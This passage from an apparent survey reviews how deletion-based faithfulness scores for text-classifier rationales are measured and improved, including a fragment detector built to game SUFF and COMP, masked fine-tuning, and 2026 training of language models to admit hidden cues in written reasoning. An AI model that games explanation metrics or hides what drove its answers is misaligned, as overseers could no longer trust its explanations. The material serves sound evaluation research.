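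- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For the rationale of a label, it gives that label a probability of 1.
- For the complement of a label, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In the running example, the system still gives the full review 0.98. It gives the rationale 1 and the complement 0, so SUFF is −0.02 and COMP is 0.98, the best possible scores for a prediction of 0.98. The words in the rationale make no difference as long as the detector recognizes the fragment. Nor can any system do better on the two scores together, because

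COMP − SUFF = [p(x) − p(c)] − [p(x) − p(r)] = p(r) − p(c) ≤ 1

Hsia and colleagues tested the system with rationales containing the top 10% of tokens. They report sufficiency with the sign reversed, so the table changes it back. The figure before each arrow is for the original classifier, and the figure after it is for the same classifier with the detector.

| Dataset and extractor | F1 | COMP (higher is better) | SUFF (lower is better) |
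|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 92.4 → 92.4 | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 92.4 → 92.4 | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 92.4 → 92.4 | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 58.4 → 58.4 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 71.4 → 71.0 | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.23 → 0.04 |
| MultiRC, random | 71.4 → 71.4 | 0.10 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.29 |

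SUFF improved little on film reviews because the original classifier was already confident when it read only the rationales. On BoolQ with LIME, where the detector was right 99.8% of the time, the two scores together reached almost exactly the theoretical limit. F1 changed only when the detector mistook full texts for fragments, and never by more than 1.5 points. With the detector, random rationales on MultiRC had a COMP of 0.75, more than twice LIME's score without it. (The paper gives identical figures for random rationales on film reviews and on BoolQ, probably through a copying error, so MultiRC is the safer example.)

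When the detector recognizes a full text, the same classifier produces the answer by the same computation as before, and the rationale is also unchanged. The rationale therefore describes that computation no better or worse than before. Yet for attention on film reviews, COMP rose from 0.18 to 0.89, because the score measured how the system treats fragments, which was now separate from how it treats full reviews.

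Although nobody would add such a detector in good faith, a classifier trained with deletion losses could learn something similar by itself. Its accuracy on full texts and the reasons behind its predictions could then stay the same.

A deletion score can improve without a loss of accuracy for two reasons. The criterion may be compatible with cross-entropy, as the algebra for sufficiency suggests, or the classifier may have learned to handle fragments separately from full inputs. Hsia and colleagues did not test whether classifiers from systems like UNIREX or IvRA handle fragments separately, but COMP rose when Chan and colleagues trained with random rationales, which is consistent with that explanation. A loss of accuracy wouldn't show that faithfulness had improved, since a classifier can get worse at its task without its rationales becoming more faithful.

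### Making masked text familiar

The main response is to train on masked texts from the start, so that the inputs in a deletion test resemble the classifier's training data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed this idea into a complete procedure in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They start with RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in masked words. But pretraining usually masks only about 12 or 15% of the words, whereas a deletion test may mask all of them. Fine-tuning on unmasked texts can also erase what a model learned about the mask token.

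Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch intact. In the other half, it draws a masking rate for each text uniformly between 0 and 100% and masks each token with that probability. At a rate of one third, the six-token film review loses two tokens on average. The labels stay the same. The validation set, which determines when training stops, contains both an intact and a masked copy of each text.

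Madsen and colleagues checked in two ways whether masked text had become familiar to the classifier. When every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. RoBERTa fell short of this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning and reached it after masked fine-tuning. They also used a statistical test called MaSF, which calculates how unusual the network's internal activations are on texts masked according to an explanation, compared with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Only models given masked fine-tuning passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar, so passing it is weak evidence.

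Across 16 datasets, with five runs each, Madsen and colleagues report that masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on intact texts and slightly improved it on some tasks. Training only on masked texts reduced performance and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning was also unstable on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two artificial question-answering tasks, where up to three of five runs with the larger RoBERTa failed. It also took about twice as many passes through the data.

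This is better than the average loss of 0.7 points that Hase and colleagues found with BERT. Their fragments kept at most half the tokens, while masked fine-tuning also includes texts with only a few words missing. This lighter masking may explain the better result, but so could the differences in network and datasets.

To measure faithfulness with this classifier, Madsen and colleagues mask the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, compute a new explanation for the remaining tokens, mask another 10%, and continue until all tokens are masked. An explanation counts as faithful if performance falls faster than it does with random masking, and the score is the average gap between the two performance curves. A classifier that loses confidence whenever any words are missing doesn't get a higher score for it, because random masking also lowers its performance.

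On SST, ranking tokens by the size of their gradients produced an average gap of 12.2 points. Masking each token in turn and recording the change in the output produced a gap of 51.6. A search for the most damaging masking order produced the largest gap, 56.4. It optimizes the score directly but takes too long for texts the length of IMDb reviews. Multiplying each gradient by its input and keeping the sign produced a gap of −3.7, which is worse than random. Methods that test tokens by masking them have an advantage when the classifier was trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues do not measure how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because they consider the score invalid for a classifier without it.

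Masked fine-tuning also penalizes the detector's trick, because calling "A film, superbly acted" negative with full confidence would raise the cross-entropy on masked copies of positive reviews. This protection weakens if researchers then add a comprehensiveness loss, which rewards that mistake.

Even without such a loss, a network could learn to process masked and intact texts differently and still be accurate on both, since the mask token always shows that words are missing. MaSF wouldn't detect this, because its reference data include masked texts. The procedure also requires a specially trained classifier, so it can't test one that is already in use.

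Training an evaluator on masked texts also does not guarantee that the rationales it scores highly consist of the words the classifier used. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect encoded labels, is trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's label for each film review and, using nothing else from the classifier, selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate when given ten of these words and 92.4% accurate when given 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself.

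### Masking during pretraining

A language model can also learn about missing words before it learns any particular task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to restore tokens hidden at random. Each training text has its own probability that any given token is hidden, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens.

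The mask token thereby acquires a learned meaning, that there is no information at this position. The influence of input token i on an output y is then

influence of token i = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with token i masked)

where ℓ_y is the score that the model converts into the probability of y. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues present this as an extension of masked fine-tuning to pretraining.

Steerling-8B's second component, a concept module, sits just before the output layer. It divides each output score into contributions from concepts that people can understand, plus a remainder. The developers compiled more than 33,000 such concepts from their training texts. The module contains 4% of the model's parameters.

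Madsen, Ismail and colleagues measured the overhead of this module by training next-token models and diffusion models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate computing power to the best model size and amount of data. The module shifted the exponents in these formulas by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and they conclude that its overhead does not grow with scale. Because the models in each pair had the same basic training objective, this result covers the overhead of the concepts but not of masking. Comparing the diffusion models with the next-token models would come closer to measuring the overhead of masking, although the two types also differ in how they generate text.

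The comparison with other models also doesn't show how much masking lowers performance. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The shortfall could come from less training, masking, the concept module or the choice of data. The result makes it unlikely that masking ruins a language model, but it gives no percentage-point estimate to compare with those for RoBERTa and BERT.

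### When the classifier cannot do the task

A deletion score can also fail because the classifier hardly uses its input. This happens with language models that classify texts by following written instructions, without training for the task. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied three such models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after fine-tuning. The tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios (identifying a person's medical occupation from a short biography).

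One study masked the words in a rationale and counted how often the predicted label changed. A higher flip rate is supposed to mean a more faithful rationale. Unlike some earlier studies, it included texts that the model had misclassified.

Before fine-tuning, the three models were between 31 and 38% accurate on e-SNLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Both Llama models answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the sentence pairs. The table shows Mistral's flip rates in percent, before and after fine-tuning. Every row except the last masks no more words than people had marked.

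| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 → 27.0 | 12.2 → 5.0 | 5.5 → 2.7 |
| Words the model named when asked | 1.0 → 16.3 | 1.7 → 7.3 | 19.3 → 8.9 |
| Words with the largest gradients | 0.0 → 50.0 | 15.0 → 12.3 | 30.3 → 15.9 |
| Words people marked | 0.7 → 50.0 | 1.7 → 18.7 | 44.0 → 14.2 |
| All words | 0.0 → 68.7 | 1.7 → 23.0 | 100.0 → 85.0 |

Before fine-tuning, masking the entire input on e-SNLI never changed Mistral's answer. The model behaved like the constant classifier, so no rationale could have scored well. On FEVER, masking a few random words changed the answer more often than masking everything. Lost information can't easily explain this, and it looks more like a reaction to strange inputs. A collapsed model can also have a high flip rate. Llama-3 was only 38% accurate on e-SNLI, yet masking everything changed 79% of its answers, presumably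 because its answer to an empty input differed from its usual one.

Fine-tuning made the models much more accurate on e-SNLI and FEVER. On e-SNLI, flip rates rose with accuracy, even when random words were deleted. Part of the increase therefore occurred because the models had started to use their input, regardless of how good the explanations were. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that poor accuracy may explain why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

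After fine-tuning, masking the words chosen by the best gradient method flipped the model's prediction more often than masking the words the model named, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named did worse than random words. Some of this gap may come from models listing too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

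On MedicalBios, where the models were already 83 to 90% accurate, further training lowered the flip rates of every kind of rationale. Over ten rounds of fine-tuning, accuracy and flip rate were negatively correlated for all three models, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.91. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more clues and could rely on the words that remained. If so, even a rationale that perfectly identified the most important words would score lower than before, because hiding a few words would change the classifier's prediction less often.

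Subtracting the flip rate for random words gives a better comparison, although it cannot remove the effect of redundant clues. For the gradient method with Mistral, this difference rose from about zero to 23 points on e-SNLI and fell from 25 to 13 points on MedicalBios. On FEVER, the method's flip rate fell from 15.0% to 12.3%, but the difference grew from 2.7 to 7.3 points. The raw and adjusted scores can therefore move in opposite directions, although with only 300 test texts the growth on FEVER could be due to chance.

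## Training methods that limit the accuracy cost

In UNIREX, the deletion losses mostly train the classifier, which has to adapt even to poorly chosen tokens, and this may reduce its accuracy. Researchers have tried to avoid this by letting the losses train the extractor too, merging the separate networks into one, requiring only that the rationale be a small set of words that preserves the label, and comparing many weightings of the losses before choosing one.

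### Correcting the extractor too

*REFER* uses the same losses as UNIREX but passes them back to the extractor. The cut that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens makes this difficult. A slight change in a token's score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the ordinary gradient is zero. REFER substitutes an estimate called AIMLE, which compares two selections:

estimated gradient = top-k(s + ε) − top-k(s − λ · g + ε)

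Here s is the list of token scores, ε is random noise, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the selection, which is negative for tokens that would lower the loss if selected. AIMLE sets the step size λ automatically. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would push the scores in the wrong direction.)

Suppose the extractor can keep two tokens of "A wonderful film, superbly acted", and its three highest scores are 2.0 for "wonderful", 1.5 for "film" and 1.2 for "superbly". It first selects "wonderful" and "film". If g is 0.1 for "film", −0.6 for "superbly" and zero for the other tokens, then with λ = 1 and no noise the adjusted scores are 1.4 for "film" and 1.8 for "superbly", so the second selection is "wonderful" and "superbly". The estimated gradient is therefore 1 for "film" and −1 for "superbly", and the next training step lowers the score of "film" and raises that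 of "superbly".

On e-SNLI, the faithfulness and plausibility losses together lowered accuracy from 90.47% to 90.33%, while SUFF improved from 0.205 to 0.059 and COMP from 0.243 to 0.329. Accuracy also held up fairly well on unfamiliar data, falling by 0.6 points on MNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs, and by 1.0 point on HANS, whose pairs are meant to mislead models that rely on shared words. UNIREX's shared version lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar customer reviews, though that was a different task.

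The next table compares the ordinary classifier with UNIREX, using Chan and colleagues' own figures. The ordinary classifier's rationales come from integrated gradients. Task performance is F1 for e-SNLI and accuracy for CoS-E.

| Dataset and system | Task performance | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 0.414 | 0.308 |
| e-SNLI, UNIREX, shared | 90.6 | 0.356 | 0.353 |
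| e-SNLI, REFER, faithfulness losses | 90.7 | 0.000 | 0.305 |
| e-SNLI, REFER, all losses | 91.1 | 0.040 | 0.309 |
| CoS-E, ordinary classifier | 63.6 | 0.378 | 0.216 |
| CoS-E, UNIREX, shared | 62.1 | 0.424 | 0.390 |
| CoS-E, REFER, faithfulness losses | 63.2 | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| CoS-E, REFER, all losses | 64.2 | 0.149 | 0.121 |

Most of REFER's improvement is in sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness (COMP) is lower than UNIREX's on both datasets, and on CoS-E the version with all losses scores below even the ordinary classifier. Comprehensiveness reduces accuracy more than sufficiency does, so REFER may keep its accuracy partly because it gains so little comprehensiveness. The differences in task performance are also small. The paper reports two F1 figures for the fully trained system on e-SNLI, 90.4 and 91.1, and the gap between them is larger than the gaps between most of the e-SNLI rows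 in the table.

A SUFF of exactly zero is surprising for a classifier that also reads full texts. The calculation may have counted negative scores as zero. The extractor and classifier may also have developed a code for the label, since the extractor now gets feedback from the classifier, as in jointly trained select-then-predict models. Training on human rationales makes such a code less likely, and the version trained on them did not reach zero.

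The rationales were less sufficient when the prediction was wrong (SUFF of 0.157) than when it was right (0.049), although a user would most want a good explanation of a wrong prediction. The losses probably contribute because they use the correct label. On a text that the classifier gets wrong, they train the rationale to support a label other than the predicted one.

### One model in three roles

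The extractor, classifier and adversary in Yu and colleagues' system are separate networks, so they can lock each other into poor choices. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, gave all three roles to one model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model reads the full text. It outputs the class probabilities and, for every class, a mask value between 0 and 1 for each token.
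2. The mask for the correct class produces two altered texts. In the rationale, a token with a mask value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its vector, and an uninformative vector supplies the other 10%. In the complement, the proportions are reversed.
3. The same model classifies both altered texts. A loss rewards it for finding the correct label in the rationale and for giving that label a low probability in the complement.
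4. This loss changes the weights only through the mask values from step 1. Ordinary cross-entropy on the full text trains the classification.

Leaving out the penalties for long or scattered masks, the total is

CE(x) + CE(r) + max(p(c) − α, 0)

where p(c) is the probability of the correct label given the complement, and α is a small threshold below which the penalty stops. The formula resembles joint training with deletion losses, but step 4 changes what it does. If "superbly" remains in the complement and p(c) is high, Chan and colleagues' default system teaches the classifier to disregard the word. In this system, the gradient instead raises the mask value of "superbly", which moves the word into the rationale. Since the masks are continuous, the method needs neither random draws nor an estimate like AIMLE.

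Brinner and Zarrieß therefore expect no loss of accuracy. That is slightly too strong, because the same network produces the masks and the class probabilities, and training the masks changes the layers they share. But their results show no sign of a loss on film reviews or on INAS, a set of 954 abstracts about invasive species that a classifier has to match to ten hypotheses. The table shows F1 scores.

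| System | INAS | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.776 | 0.965 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.777 | 0.975 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 0.753 | 0.930 |
| Yu and colleagues' method with adversary | 0.703 | 0.955 |
| A2R | 0.654 | 0.955 |

A difference of 0.010 on the film reviews corresponds to about two reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains over the standard classifier to chance. All the select-then-predict models did worse than the standard classifier, especially on INAS, the harder task.

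The deletion scores were also good, although they aren't comparable with those from UNIREX or REFER because they average over rationales containing 5 to 95% of the text. COMP was 0.697 on INAS and 0.851 on film reviews, against 0.587 and 0.827 for the best post hoc method, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. For SUFF, the two methods tied on film reviews, but the post hoc method did better on INAS (−0.012 against 0.088). Brinner and Zarrieß point out that a few informative words scattered through a text give the best sufficiency, while their method favors long unbroken passages because people tend to mark those.

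They applied the post hoc methods to the standard classifier rather than to their own. The higher COMP could mean that their masks are better explanations, or that mask training produced a classifier whose predictions degrade more easily when words are removed. Running the Shapley method on both classifiers would help distinguish these possibilities. The model's speed is a clearer advantage, because it produces its rationale in the same pass as its prediction, while the Shapley method needs hundreds of passes.

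The method also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The classifier never trains on the blended texts, so training may produce masks that exploit its odd reactions to them. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that these reactions differ from text to text and largely cancel out over the training set. Training the classifier on masked texts would address the problem more directly, but the classifier would then no longer learn from intact texts alone. The method also takes longer to train, because each step needs a second pass through the model and learning the masks takes more rounds than learning the labels.

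### A small set of words that preserves the label

A rationale could be required to preserve only the predicted label, rather than a high predicted probability. The ideal rationale is then the smallest set of words that preserves the label. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that finding this set for a trained network is NP-complete, even in the simplest case, where fixed values replace all the other words. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general. Getting reliably close to the smallest size is also intractable, so they trained networks to output a small set themselves, a method they call sufficient subset training.

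The network has two outputs, the class probabilities and a score between 0 and 1 for each token. Tokens that score at least 0.5 form the rationale. The network then reads the text again with the other tokens replaced, and training minimizes

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is cross-entropy on the full text. L_faith is cross-entropy on the rationale, with the network's full-text prediction as the target label. L_card is the sum of the token scores, which favors short rationales. For example, if "wonderful" scores 0.9, "superbly" 0.7, "film" 0.2 and the other three tokens 0.05 each, the rationale is "wonderful" and "superbly", and L_card is 1.95.

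The target is the predicted label, so the rationale also has to account for the network's mistakes. But L_faith alone would not penalize a classifier that gives the same output for every input.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on what replaces the tokens outside the rationale. Bassan and colleagues tried replacing them with BERT's mask token and with randomly chosen tokens. The last column of the table shows the share of test texts whose label stayed the same under the replacement used in training.

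| Dataset and replacement | Change in accuracy (points) | Text kept (%) | Label preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, mask token | −0.89 | 29.0 | 98.1 |
| IMDb, random tokens | −0.87 | 49.7 | 95.7 |
| SNLI, mask token | −0.32 | 39.0 | 95.9 |
| SNLI, random tokens | −0.61 | 53.7 | 95.4 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point, but the rationales were long, since half of an IMDb review is often more than a hundred words. On images, the rationales were much smaller, but accuracy sometimes fell further. A network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept only 0.46% of each image and lost 4.7 points of accuracy, and even then the predicted label stayed the same in only 81% of cases.

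The length penalty may have had little influence on the text datasets, where its weight ξ was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, while λ was 1. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that as ξ approached zero, the network kept 50% of the input, apparently because the untrained scores start near the threshold of 0.5. Training with random tokens also produced rationales close to half the length of the text. A random half of each text would have been a useful comparison, especially on IMDb, where almost any large part of a review reveals the verdict.

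The training also wasn't always necessary. On IMDb with the mask token, a post hoc search called SIS found rationales for an ordinary classifier. They contained 22.6% of the text and preserved the label 97.9% of the time. They were shorter than the trained network's rationales and nearly as reliable, and the search didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but each rationale took about 15 seconds to find instead of milliseconds. On SNLI the trained network had an advantage, because SIS's rationales preserved the label only 49% of the time.

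A rationale that is sufficient under one replacement for the remaining tokens may be insufficient under another. On SNLI, the network trained with the mask token preserved its label in 95.9% of texts when the mask token was the replacement, but in only 44.8% when random tokens were. Training with random tokens and then testing with the mask token gave 93.1% on SNLI and 77.7% on IMDb. Bassan and colleagues suggest alternating the replacements during training, which they had not tried. The loss also does not require the rationale to be comprehensive.

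### Comparing the models on a Pareto front

All of these methods add up several losses, so their results depend on the weights. Multi-objective optimization deals with this by comparing a range of models. Take three invented ones:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | SUFF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.20 |
| B | 92 | 0.05 |
| C | 91 | 0.12 |

B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B are harder to rank, since A is more accurate and B has the more sufficient rationales. They form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Choosing B over A means three more errors per 100 texts in return for a SUFF that is 0.15 lower. The front shows this trade-off but can't determine whether it is worth making.

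A common way to find the front is to minimize a weighted sum, such as the error rate in percent plus t times SUFF, for many values of t. This selects A when t is below 20 and B when t is above 20. The search can miss models on the front, though. If C were 93% accurate, it would be on the front because it would be more accurate than B and more sufficient than A. But no value of t would select it, because its sum is lower than A's only when t is above 25 and lower than B's only when t is below about 14.

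If both losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys), weighted sums of them can trace the whole Pareto front. Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer of their language models because the losses are convex in that layer's weights.

The second objective was plausibility, not faithfulness. Training does not use the explanation method (LIME in the main experiments), so the classifier cannot learn to manipulate it directly.

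Resck and colleagues checked faithfulness separately afterward by computing deletion scores for LIME's explanations. Of the nine models they selected, seven improved in sufficiency, by up to 0.40, and six worsened in comprehensiveness, by up to 0.10. One would expect these changes from a loss that trains the classifier to respond to rationales by themselves but has no term for the text outside them.

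They also compared their method with an earlier one that trains BERT's attention to match human rationales. On hate-speech data with three classes, the earlier method was more accurate (67.5% against 66.5%) and its rationales were more comprehensive (0.53 against 0.40), while theirs agreed slightly better with people and were slightly more sufficient. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which measures matter most.

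A Pareto front for accuracy and plausibility may leave out the most faithful model, because a model that is slightly worse on both can still have much better deletion scores. Replacing plausibility with a deletion score would fix this only if the score reliably measured faithfulness. Hsia and colleagues' fragment detector, for example, would dominate almost every model that wasn't built to exploit the score.

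### Language models that explain themselves in writing

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2026 several groups trained them to make that reasoning more faithful. These experiments are only indirect evidence about rationales made of selected tokens. Written reasoning can introduce ideas that are not in the input, and the model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so training on the reasoning can change the answer in ways that training an extractor would not.

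*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called REMUL. A "speaker" model writes its reasoning and an answer. The reasoning is cut off after 25, 50 and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models each continue it from every cut. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

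Rewarding agreement alone made the speakers less accurate. Sivakumaran and colleagues then tried adding a reward for correct answers to the agreement reward. In REMUL itself, they instead trained for accuracy in a separate stage after the faithfulness training. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights with cross-entropy on the answer only, so this stage did not directly train the wording of the reasoning.

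The table shows the average change from the original model, in percentage points, over four sets of reasoning problems. "Hints admitted" comes from a test in which the question includes a suggested answer, and is the share of changed answers for which the model acknowledges the hint's influence.

| Training | Qwen3, accuracy | Qwen3, hints admitted | Phi4, accuracy | Phi4, hints admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
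| Faithfulness only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Combining accuracy and faithfulness in one reward lowered both, and the reward for correct answers hardly rose during training. REMUL's two-stage method more than recovered the lost accuracy and kept over half of the gain in faithfulness. But the original model is a lenient baseline, because REMUL also trained on correct answers. Compared with models trained only on correct answers, REMUL was about 1 point less accurate for Qwen3 and 1.5 points less accurate for Phi4. Some accuracy was therefore still lost, though the two methods also taught the correct answers in different ways.

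*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded reasoning that lets a simulator predict what the model would have answered to a different question. In the main setting, the prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the simulator has to predict the model's answer without the cue. On a two-label version of SNLI, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points, even though the training did not reward correct answers. Hase and Potts suspect that adding such a reward would remove the cost, but REMUL's failed combination suggests that how researchers add it matters.

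The training worked much less well for cues against an answer, such as those that mark an option as incorrect. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53 to 57 for these cues and from 34 to 72 for cues in favor of an answer.

When Hase and Potts used varied questions instead of cues, simulation improved on two datasets mainly because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even for a simulator that didn't see the reasoning. This resembles a classifier adapting to its rationale, but with written reasoning as the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also scores explanations by how well they predict behavior, shows how this predictability can conflict with usefulness. A model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb", and no others, is very easy to explain but follows a poor policy.

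Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. They did not measure whether the models became less accurate at the tasks. They also labeled insertions as influential or not before training and never updated the labels, so the correlation may have risen partly because the models' decisions drifted toward the old labels.

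Better scores on the trained measure do not always help an observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested trained explanations with five simulators of different strengths. The explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the trained models' confident, specific claims about their own behavior were often wrong.
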